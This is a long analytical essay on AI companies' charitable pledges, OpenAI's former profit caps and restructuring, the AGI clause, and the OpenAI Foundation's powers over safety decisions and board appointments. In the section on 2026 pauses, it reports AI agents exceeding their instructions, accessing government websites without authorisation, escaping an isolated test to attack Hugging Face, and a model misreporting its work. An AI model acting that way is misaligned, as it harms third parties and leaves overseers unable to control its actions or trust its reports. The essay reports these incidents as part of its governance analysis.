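In the prospectus, Anthropic calls the pledges voluntary and revocable, and leaves the timing and the recipients open. No recipient could therefore sue a founder who changed their mind, and a founder can't miss a deadline while still alive. The founders are held to their pledges by their reputations. All seven made the same promise publicly, in a document that investors and journalists have read closely, so breaking it would be embarrassing. Nobody knows whether that is enough to make each of them give away about $16 billion.

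The founders can give to charities, their own foundations, or donor-advised funds. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor permanently gives up ownership of the money and usually takes the tax deduction immediately, but can advise on grants later, and the law sets no deadline for making them. Founders could therefore fulfil the pledge before any working charity received money.

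They could also fulfil it without losing control of Anthropic. A founder remains a member of the LLC that casts 50.1% of the general vote as long as they keep 2% of the ordinary shares they held at the listing. They could therefore give away 98% and still help decide how the LLC votes, and the pledge lets them keep ten times the stake they need. On a small scale, Amodei already controls votes on shares he does not own. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports, citing the prospectus, that he can vote 4,621,120 shares that belong to donor-advised funds, under proxies the funds cannot withdraw. Those shares were worth about $384 million at the offering price. The pledge is a safeguard against the founders keeping the money, but it does almost nothing to change who decides how Anthropic's models are used.

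### Where the figure of 20% comes from

Anthropic says that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good, before any additions to the fund. The figure combines the fund, the founders' pledge and a donation match, in which employees pledge some of their equity and the company matches it. About half of the staff take part in the match.

Of Anthropic's 20% total, the fund contributes 5%. The founders own about 10% of the company, so 80% of their stakes adds about 8%. That leaves about 7% for the employees' pledges and the company's match. At the early-December valuation, 20% of Anthropic would be worth about $326 billion.

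The 20% total combines promises that are not equally binding. The company would own the 5% itself, and the founders can revoke their 8%. The employees' part may be firmer if the programme transfers shares to charities when staff sign up, but a pledge to give later would be more like the founders' pledge. The total is best understood as the amount that would reach the public if everyone, including the company, kept their word.

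### What the OpenAI Foundation has given

The OpenAI Foundation has a stronger legal position. It already owns its shares in OpenAI's for-profit company, and because they are charitable assets, nobody may hand them back to investors or staff. A New York Times report of 1 December 2026, based on a new tax filing and excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), put the Foundation's end-of-2025 holdings at $140.2 billion in equity and rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares. That made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation, and OpenAI's valuation has risen since.

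Its giving has been tiny by comparison. The nonprofit's yearly expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the year OpenAI created its for-profit business, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). It granted $7.6 million in 2024. In 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, which was 0.02% of what it owned at the end of that year. The comparison is slightly unfair because the Foundation began 2025 with only about $14 million on hand and received its stake in October.

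The pace has picked up since. In October 2025 the Foundation committed $25 billion, with no time frame, and in March 2026 it promised to grant at least $1 billion over the following year. By early December it had approved $1 billion in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Times report. It has therefore approved the $1 billion it promised in March, but has not yet paid it all out. At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion commitment would take 25 years to fulfil.

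The Foundation is not a private foundation, so it can give much less than the 5% minimum that private foundations must spend each year, which in its case would be more than $8 billion. There are defensible reasons for going slowly: its wealth consists almost entirely of shares and rights to shares in an unlisted company, and a charity that was making small grants two years ago can't sensibly suddenly start giving away billions. OpenAI's planned listing in 2027 would weaken the first reason by making the shares easier to sell.

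Company insiders have a large say in where the money goes. Bret Taylor chairs both the Foundation and OpenAI, and Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) names OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba as head of the Foundation's work on AI resilience. Anna Makanju, a former OpenAI vice president, runs its work with civil society. The head of life sciences, Jacob Trefethen, came instead from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. In 2025 OpenAI convened an advisory commission that included the labour leader Dolores Huerta. The commission recommended much more money for the nonprofit and extensive consultation with communities that AI affects, but its advice was not binding.

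Taylor says the purpose is to use AI to solve humanity's hardest problems while helping society prepare for the risks. Mittendorf cautions that grants are only part of what a charity like this should answer for. He thinks it is equally important to ask whether the product serves humanity, which tax forms can't show.

### Comparing the promises

| | Amount | What stops the giver backing out | Who chooses the recipients |
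|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of shares, about $82 billion in early December 2026 | Nothing announced so far, beyond reputation | Anthropic |
| Founders' pledge | 80% of their stakes, over $110 billion at the offering price | Reputation | Each founder |
| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025, of which it has committed $25 billion without a deadline | Charity law protects the assets, but sets no date for spending them | The Foundation's board |

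The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is the most secure of the three, because investors have already given it up. Anthropic could give its fund similar protection by transferring the shares to an independent charity or signing a contract with one, but it would lose some of the flexibility it values. The founders could do the same with their stakes now.

None of these arrangements lets the public choose the recipients. Larks's worry about the windfall clause, that control of a vast charitable budget is a prize in itself, applies here too, most of all to the founders. Even if Anthropic, its founders and its staff all keep their promises in full, private owners will still hold about 80% of the shares, with no limit on what they can earn.

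## Limits on what investors can take

When OpenAI set up a for-profit company in March 2019, its contracts capped the total return each investor and employee could receive. Anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. This goes further than a pledge, because investors never own the excess and so nobody has to persuade them to give it up later. But OpenAI removed the caps in October 2025, before it had ever made a profit.

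### How the capped returns worked

OpenAI needed billions of dollars from investors to pay for computing. OpenAI (2019) described its new company, OpenAI LP, as a hybrid of a nonprofit and a business. The nonprofit controlled this limited partnership as general partner, while investors and employees were limited partners with a claim on profits but no control. The first investors, including Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, could receive at most 100 times what they invested. OpenAI negotiated each investor's cap in advance and expected to set lower caps in later rounds.

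In TechCrunch's example, someone who invests $10 million can receive at most $1 billion. Suppose the $10 million buys a claim to 1% (an invented figure) of everything the company ever pays out. Once total payouts reach $100 billion, the investor has received $1 billion and the claim ends. If payouts eventually reach $500 billion, the cap leaves the investor with $1 billion instead of $5 billion, and the other $4 billion goes to the nonprofit.

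A cap of 100 times the original investment matters only if the company does extraordinarily well. An investor would have to earn about 36% a year for 15 years to reach it. OpenAI argued that the multiple matched the risk, and predicted that success would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed investors and staff. Nearly all the profit would then go to the nonprofit, but investors might keep almost everything if OpenAI became only a very successful software company.

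OpenAI also allowed only a minority of its nonprofit's directors to hold stakes in the partnership, and barred those who did from voting on payments to investors and employees.

### Who would be paid first

The nonprofit would be among the last to receive a share of OpenAI's profits. In January 2023, as Microsoft prepared a large new investment, Semafor reported that Microsoft would take 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its money. After that, Microsoft would take 49%, other investors 49%, and the nonprofit 2%. Fortune (2023) also reported that Microsoft would get nearly half of the returns up to a fixed cap, and that OpenAI would keep whatever it did not owe to investors and employees.

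Fortune separately reported that Microsoft could receive at most $105 billion, which was the $13 billion it had invested plus $92 billion in profit. On the terms Semafor described, OpenAI would have had to earn about $17 billion for Microsoft to recover its investment and another $188 billion for it to reach its cap. The nonprofit's 2% of that $188 billion would have been less than $4 billion. Apple was then earning about $100 billion a year, while OpenAI had expected to lose $544 million in 2022.

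The caps also changed over time. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online post collecting public evidence, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now", apparently for new investors. It also cites 2023 reports in The Information and The Economist that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. If the increases compounded, the $1 billion limit in the example above would reach $6.2 billion after ten years and about $38 billion after twenty. If these reports were right, the caps were already due to weaken before OpenAI abolished them, because a limit that grows faster than the business may never take effect.

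### What replaced the caps

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and replaced investors' capped claims with ordinary shares. The old claims entitled investors only to a share of profits, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains, but the new shares could grow in value without limit. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake worth about $130 billion and kept the power to appoint the company's directors. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft received about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

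Microsoft exchanged its claim on OpenAI's profits, about 49% according to The Decoder, for a smaller percentage stake. But the new stake was worth about $135 billion on the day of the exchange, more than the $105 billion that Fortune had reported as the most Microsoft could collect under the earlier arrangement.

The Foundation also received a warrant, which is a right to buy shares later at a set price. It pays out if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, which would take growth of almost 17% a year. The further the price is above that threshold, the more shares the Foundation gets, though OpenAI has not explained the exact formula.

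Suppose a share cost $100 at the restructuring and the warrant covers a million shares at $1,000 each. If the price in October 2040 is $900, the warrant is worthless. At $1,500, the Foundation gains $500 on each share, or $500 million, which is worth about 333,000 shares. At $3,000, it gains $2 billion, worth about 667,000 shares. OpenAI measures the price when the warrant expires, so if the price rose above $1,000 in 2035 but fell back below it by October 2040, the Foundation would apparently gain nothing.

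This warrant may never pay out, but the Foundation's tax filing probably values it at $26.8 billion. The filing lists that amount as rights to shares, and 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026) describes the Foundation's holdings as equity and warrants.

### Comparing 26% with the excess

Whether the nonprofit would have done better under the caps depends on the value of the company, V, and the most that all the capped investors and employees could ever claim, C. Under the caps, the nonprofit would have been left with V − C, or with nothing if V was smaller than C. Under the new terms it has 0.26V. The nonprofit would therefore have had more under the caps if V is greater than C/0.74.

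Nobody outside OpenAI can work out the exact threshold, because C is not public. *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* (2025), a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine put C at about $272 billion. With that figure, the threshold is $368 billion, which is less than the roughly $500 billion OpenAI was worth when it removed the caps.

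| Value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's part under the caps, if C is $272 billion | 26% of the company |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion |
| $368 billion | $96 billion | $96 billion |
| $500 billion | $228 billion | $130 billion |
| $1.25 trillion | $978 billion | $325 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.73 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The formula ignores dilution and the warrant, though the warrant would matter mainly at valuations higher than the one in the table's bottom row. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion and $15 billion in November at $1.25 trillion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. If those valuations include the new money and the Foundation bought no shares, these two rounds alone reduced its stake from 26% to about 22%. The stake would then have been worth $275 billion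 in November, not the $325 billion in the table.

New investment would have reduced the nonprofit's share under the caps as well. If the investors of 2026 had put in the same $137 billion with a cap of five times, they would have added $685 billion to C. The nonprofit's share of a $1.25 trillion company would then have been $293 billion instead of $978 billion, hardly more than it has now. With a cap of two times, it would have been $704 billion. The comparison therefore depends heavily on what cap new investors would have accepted, which nobody knows.

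Uncertainty, by contrast, raises the value of a claim on the excess above C, and the future of AI is very uncertain. The formula treats today's valuation as the final result, but a company valued at $500 billion might have an even chance of ending up worth $100 billion or $900 billion. With C at $272 billion, the nonprofit would get nothing in the bad case and $628 billion in the good one. The average is $314 billion, well above the $228 billion in the table. The nonprofit's 26% stake would still average $130 billion.

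### Whether the nonprofit got a fair price

Mowshowitz thinks the nonprofit lost at least $250 billion and perhaps more than $500 billion. The Midas Project, a group that campaigns for closer scrutiny of AI companies, put the loss at tens or hundreds of billions. With Levine's figure for C, the loss is only $98 billion at the October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, and the company would have to be worth about $705 billion for the loss to reach $250 billion. The loss would be smaller still if, as Mowshowitz believed, Levine's estimate was too low when he made it, and the money OpenAI has raised since would reduce it further. Mowshowitz bases his higher figures on a possible stock-market listing at $1 trillion and on his view that most of OpenAI's possible future profits lie in outcomes where it is worth more than that.

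The journalist Garrison Lovely, whom Mowshowitz quotes, considered a far more extreme outcome. He used the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of the value of artificial general intelligence to value OpenAI at $30.9 trillion. Microsoft would have received less than 1% of that under its cap, and the nonprofit most of the rest. Mowshowitz calls the calculation "deeply silly" as a valuation, and it is certainly not a forecast, but it is relevant to private capture because the caps were meant for a world in which AI earns such sums. In that world the Foundation's stake would leave roughly three quarters of the company to other shareholders, before any payment from the warrant.

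OpenAI defends the exchange by saying that the Foundation now has money it can use. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, described the stake as a path to major resources "before AGI arrives". Under the caps, the nonprofit might have waited decades for investors to collect their share, but it can donate or sell ordinary shares much earlier. It is also better off with ordinary shares than under the caps if OpenAI earns less than expected. OpenAI adds that independent financial advisers assisted the board, which approved the terms unanimously, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware did not oppose them. The unanimous vote is weak evidence of fairness, however, because all but one of the directors who approved the exchange for the nonprofit were also going to sit on the for-profit company's board.

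A stronger argument is that investors would not have financed OpenAI on the old terms, so keeping the caps would have given the nonprofit a larger claim on a company that was worth less. If C was $272 billion, the restructuring would have had to raise OpenAI's value from $500 billion to about $877 billion to make a 26% stake worth as much as the excess had been. OpenAI's valuation has since passed that level, but part of the rise is money that investors put in, and much of the rest might have happened without the restructuring.

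Mowshowitz accepts that new investors might have insisted on uncapped shares, but denies that OpenAI therefore had to lift the caps on money it had already received. He also dismisses the worry that earlier investors would have asked for refunds, since they had bought in at valuations below $200 billion and the company was now worth $500 billion. This is a good reply about bargaining over price, but it is less convincing about Microsoft, which held rights over OpenAI's technology and could make any restructuring difficult. Fortune reported that the negotiations took nearly a year and caused tension between the two companies.

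The nonprofit probably gave up a great deal in the outcomes where private capture would be greatest, and gained security in the more ordinary ones. Whether that was a fair trade in October 2025 depends on C and on the odds of an extreme outcome. The weakness of a cap is that it lasts only as long as whoever is entitled to the excess insists on receiving it. Here the nonprofit agreed to give up its claim, and no investor broke the contract or beat it in court. An independent recipient with no seat on the company's board might have refused or asked for more.

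OpenAI has since prepared to sell shares to the public. It filed listing papers confidentially in June 2026, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026).

### The AGI clause

Besides capping the money investors could take, OpenAI limited Microsoft's access to its technology through a contract term called the AGI clause. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI when it first invested in July 2019. The contract defined AGI as a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). If OpenAI built such a system, it could cut off Microsoft's access to its technology.

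OpenAI's board would decide whether the company had reached AGI, according to the trade site AI Productivity. Declaring AGI could have cost Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, its licence. This gave the board a strong bargaining position, but it also gave Microsoft a strong reason to dispute the declaration. The clause would have kept the most powerful system under a company that answered to a nonprofit, but it gave the public no say in how that company used the system.

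The companies reportedly added a financial test. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* relayed a report by The Information that the two had defined AGI as OpenAI making at least $100 billion in profits. Thurrott had not read the original report and assumed this meant annual profits. OpenAI was on course for only about $4 billion in revenue in 2024. Under such a test, Microsoft could have kept access to a system that outperformed people at most work, as long as OpenAI had not made enough money. The figure is close to Microsoft's reported limit of $105 billion, so the purpose may have been to let Microsoft collect most of its return before losing access.

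The October 2025 agreement took the decision away from OpenAI's board by requiring a panel of independent experts to verify any claim to have reached AGI. Microsoft would keep access to OpenAI's models through 2032 even if the panel verified AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. According to OpenAI, Microsoft's rights also remained exclusive until AGI. Microsoft could therefore still lose some rights if OpenAI declared AGI, but it would no longer lose access to the models.

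In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that the AGI definition and process were unchanged. On 27 April they changed the agreement again, making the payments to Microsoft "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026) compared the two statements and read that phrase as the end of the AGI clause. The Irish Times reported that the companies had scrapped the clause. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the newspaper that the company had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty".

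The table compares the two agreements, with the current terms as OpenAI (2026) describes them and the percentages from The Irish Times.

| | October 2025 | Since 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| OpenAI's sales through other cloud companies | Restricted until AGI | Allowed for all products, though Microsoft's Azure normally gets them first |
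| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | 20% of revenue, at risk if OpenAI reached AGI | Same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | 20% of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models | None |

The Irish Times reported that Microsoft will keep a licence after 2032, which conflicts with OpenAI's own wording. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported another revision in July, but the loss of exclusivity it describes was already part of the April terms. OpenAI can still hold back some of its work. It said in April that it was winding down the transfer of its most advanced research, except for what Microsoft needs to sell products.

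Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue is therefore the one capped return that survives. AI Magazine's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn in New Deal* puts the limit at $38 billion, which is 20% of $190 billion in revenue. At its current revenue of about $50 billion a year, OpenAI would take almost four years to reach the limit, so the cap would save it little unless its sales grow. Any saving would also benefit all of OpenAI's shareholders, including Microsoft, whereas the excess under the 2019 caps went to the nonprofit.

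### DeepMind's bid for independence

OpenAI could set terms in 2019 because investors wanted to buy in. The founders of DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, obtained the promise of an ethics board as part of the sale. They later spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, but by then Google owned all of DeepMind's shares. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that the founders had considered a legal form that nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build.

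Google ended the talks, and DeepMind told its staff so in April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, Google Brain, which tied the laboratory more closely to the parent company.

DeepMind had little to bargain with. It lost £477 million in 2019 and depended on Google for money and computing, and its founders evidently had no contractual right to take the company out of Google. Its main threat was that its researchers would leave. Microsoft gave up exclusivity because OpenAI could offer it something in return, whereas Google would have given up control of research it was already paying for.

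## Control by a nonprofit at OpenAI

When OpenAI removed its caps on investors' returns in October 2025, its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim to profits above those caps. The Foundation still appoints every director of the for-profit company, and one of its committees can stop the release of a model. These powers limit how OpenAI uses its technology much more than they limit who profits from it. They also depend on a small group of directors, most of whom sit on the boards of both the Foundation and the company.

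### How the Foundation controls the company

The main terms are in the memorandum of understanding (MOU) that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists much the same commitments.

The Foundation controls the company through a special share class, OpenAI's Class N common stock, which gives it the sole power to appoint directors and also lets it remove them. Its 26% stake consists of separate, ordinary shares. Bracy and Orson Aguilar point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026) that the Foundation could therefore sell the whole stake and still choose the board.

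The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the business or issue more Class N stock. With some exceptions for Class B shares, it needs approval to create any other shares that vote on directors, so investors can't dilute the Foundation's control by creating a new share class. The Foundation's board can give up its special shares, although its directors would have to justify this as serving the mission. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or to a charter amendment that weakens the shares.

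Selling its ordinary shares would weaken the Foundation in one respect, by making it easier for other shareholders to remove directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group of legal advocates, AI policy campaigners and a former OpenAI employee, reports that the company's charter also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders other than the Foundation can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share has one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the other votes must support it. If the Foundation had sold its stake, two-thirds would be enough. The Foundation could appoint a replacement for a removed director, but directors would know that they might lose their seats if they displeased investors.

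Dismissing the chief executive may be harder than appointing directors. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), bylaws adopted in October 2025 require two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors to approve a dismissal, whereas a simple majority of the nonprofit's board used to be enough. This analysis comes from David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified as an expert for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI. If he is right, three of the eight non-employee directors could keep Sam Altman in office unless the Foundation first replaced some of them.

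### The duty to put the mission first

The company's charter exempts safety and security from the balancing that directors of a public benefit corporation normally do. On these issues, directors must consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest".

Suppose a new model would bring in $20 billion a year but could help criminals break into hospital computers. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the revenue against the danger, but OpenAI's directors may not count the shareholders' gain at all. A director who wanted to release the model could still argue that the revenue serves the mission, for example by paying for safety research or keeping OpenAI ahead of less careful competitors. The duty therefore stops directors from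 openly citing shareholders' gain as a reason to take a risk, but can't easily stop them from being motivated by it.

The charter does not define "safety and security". Under the MOU, the phrase includes every decision of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, but the committee's powers come partly from a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI has not published.

### How the committee can stop a release

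OpenAI created the committee in May 2024. Altman was a member, and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). That September, Altman left the committee, and it gained the authority to delay launches (Fortune, 2024). Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how a decision about a risky model reaches the committee. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the model and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone acting in his place, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can overrule that decision by demanding more safeguards or halting the release.

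The committee can block a release even when the model meets the company's own standards. If the advisory group found a model's hacking ability to be within the permitted limits and Altman approved its release, the committee could still refuse. The company also agreed by contract to give the committee "an effective approval right", so overriding it should breach that contract as well as the MOU. But OpenAI has disclosed nothing about the contract, according to a later review by Not For Private Gain (2026).

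The committee's discretion is especially important because the written standards are out of date. OpenAI last updated the Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and intended to specify safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities before any model reached that level. In 2026 it classified its Astra model as critical in cybersecurity before it had specified those safeguards. It said in August that it would update the framework, but it was working out safeguards as it went along.

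Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements with the states largely confirmed powers the committee already had, as The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* reports. But the agreements make those powers harder to remove quietly, because the Foundation must tell the California attorney general in advance about any material change.

### Whether the committee has ever used its power

In that November 2025 interview, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one. In May 2026, he said under oath during the trial of Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He added that nobody had pushed back.

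This is the best evidence that the committee has influence. But Kolter described requests that OpenAI accepted, and the public does not know which models were delayed or for how long. There is no known case of the committee stopping a release that the chief executive was determined to make.

The pauses of 2026 do not provide one either. OpenAI suspended some training and testing when Astra approached the critical level. In September it paused training of its most advanced models after AI agents exceeded their instructions, in some cases accessing government websites without authorisation. On 28 September it withheld another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done.

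CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* and Beaumont's (2026) *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* both attribute the decision to the company and don't mention the committee. The committee's proceedings are confidential, so it may have been involved without being mentioned. But executives could have made all these decisions themselves, which makes the pauses weak evidence that the nonprofit controls the company.

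OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test and, in July 2026, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI staff had connected suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. These were safety decisions, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures. OpenAI said that the committee would oversee the investigation.

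The power to halt a release is little use against harm that a model does before release. The committee's remit also includes model development, so it could presumably have demanded changes to the tests, but only if it knew about them. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they had dedicated staff. The Foundation still had no chief executive in September 2026.

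The Foundation could probably fix this itself. The MOU requires the company to provide, free of charge, the staff, research and technology that the Foundation reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. So far the Foundation seems to have used its money more than this right. At the trial Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

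### Where the powers stop

The duty to put the mission first does not cover how OpenAI shares its profits, and neither the MOU nor the Delaware list includes an equivalent duty that does. The MOU made the attorney general's consent depend on the restructuring being financially fair to the nonprofit, but that condition applied only to that transaction. The company also provides free services to the Foundation, which have some value but are not a share of profits.

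The closest thing to a promise about distribution is "broadly distributed benefits", a principle in the OpenAI Charter, which the company must publish. However, the company's certificate of incorporation does not include the Charter's specific commitments, and Not For Private Gain argues that they would be legally binding only if it did. Nothing in the terms requires OpenAI to cut prices, pay money to the public or limit what shareholders earn.

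The Foundation can influence these decisions indirectly, by appointing company directors who favour low prices or wide access. Its own directors owe a duty to the mission in everything they do, and "benefits all of humanity" could reasonably include sharing the gains. But the company directors would have to weigh the mission against shareholders' interests, as the directors of any other public benefit corporation must.

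| Decision at OpenAI's company | What its directors must consider | What the Foundation can do |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Only the mission | Demand safeguards or halt the release |
| Selling the business or changing the mission | The mission, shareholders and others affected, unless safety is at stake | Refuse approval |
| Setting prices, paying dividends or lobbying | The mission, shareholders and others affected | Replace directors |

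Decisions about who may use the most powerful systems fall between these rows. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". Since the restructuring, the Foundation has had no such right beyond its powers over safety decisions and board appointments. The committee could reasonably treat it as a security matter if OpenAI gave one government exclusive use of a powerful hacking model, but would have a much weaker case if OpenAI refused a competitor access to an ordinary AI model for business use. OpenAI has not explained which of these decisions it counts as security matters. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the committee reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon.

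### Two boards with mostly the same members

The Foundation's power over the company is a weak safeguard if the same people direct both. In October 2025, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. In July 2026, OpenAI added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September. If nobody has left, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board.

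To remove a company director for neglecting the mission, most of those nine would have to vote against a colleague, and perhaps admit that they had neglected it too. If they see themselves mainly as directors of the company, the special shares would protect them from large investors such as Microsoft without making them more accountable to the public, and the arrangement would itself be a form of private capture. Not For Private Gain notes that founders often use similar powers to entrench themselves.

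In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* had argued that OpenAI had functioned as a for-profit at least since November 2023, when the board fired Altman and then took him back. Kolter's testimony that the nonprofit's committee has delayed models weakens Weissman's claim. It doesn't resolve the broader worry about the nonprofit's control, because delaying a model is a much smaller step than replacing the company's leaders. According to Transformer, the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman.

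Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, is a more moderate critic. She thinks the final terms protect the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. But she told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She also warned that outsiders can hardly judge how well OpenAI is governed, because the company does not have to disclose much.

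Two directors, Vélez and Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Most of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides whether a relationship could compromise a director's judgment. Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training from the company's compliance officer and outside lawyers on the separate duties of each role.

The Foundation's finances create another conflict, because its wealth rises with shareholders' profits, which its committee is supposed to ignore. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant, which rewards the Foundation only for very fast growth, could make the committee favour speed over caution. The effect may be small for any one release, because a disaster would also lower the share price and the warrant depends on the price in 2040.

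OpenAI defends the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance". Directors who attend the company's meetings do hear about problems sooner, and the company can't as easily withhold information from them. But Kolter can already attend every company board and committee meeting as an observer, without a vote or a duty to shareholders. OpenAI could give other Foundation directors the same access.

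### Directors who serve only the Foundation

The MOU required that, within a year of the restructuring, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works to make advanced AI act in line with human interests. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee and is a non-voting observer at the company's board meetings.

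Christiano's views make him unlikely to approve OpenAI's decisions without scrutiny. He has warned of a real risk that people could irreversibly lose control of AI in the near future, and has said that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to make this risk acceptably low (Jordan News, *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*, 2026). He is also a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models. He will recuse himself there from model evaluations and from anything involving OpenAI.

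Christiano's appointment meets the deadline under Delaware's summary, which requires at least two Foundation directors who do not serve on the company's board, because he and Kolter make two. It may not meet the deadline under California's MOU, which refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) in addition to Kolter. Christiano qualifies if "current" means a director at the time of the deadline, but not if it means someone who was already a director in October 2025. OpenAI's own description, that a second director would "transition" to serving only the Foundation, fits the stricter reading.

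Adding Christiano left the number of people on both boards unchanged, whereas moving an existing director off the company's board would have reduced it. He and Kolter, the two directors who sit only on the Foundation's board, are a small minority there. They have more weight on the committee, which had four members in late 2025, three of whom also sat on the company's board. If the other members are the same, Christiano's arrival makes the split three to two, so he and Kolter need only one more vote for a majority. That gives them a realistic chance of stopping a dangerous model, but almost no chance of changing who runs OpenAI or how it shares its profits.

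### Companies owned by foundations elsewhere

Foundations have controlled large businesses in northern Europe for decades. In Denmark, they control the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg through shares with extra votes, while outside investors own much of both companies. This structure makes these foundations the closest large group of precedents for nonprofit control of OpenAI.

Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has led much of the research on companies owned by foundations. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), he and his colleagues found that such companies in Denmark replaced their managers less often and survived longer than companies with other kinds of owner. Thomsen and Caspar Rose had earlier found that foundation-owned companies on the Danish stock market performed no worse financially than others. Nonprofit control therefore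 need not ruin a business, despite what investors in OpenAI might fear.

Henry Hansmann and Thomsen's *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), which bears more directly on the overlap between OpenAI's boards, found that foundation-owned companies did better financially when the foundation's board kept more distance from the company's management. The finding is a correlation, and better companies may find it easier to keep the two apart, but it gives little support to OpenAI's argument that shared directors improve governance.

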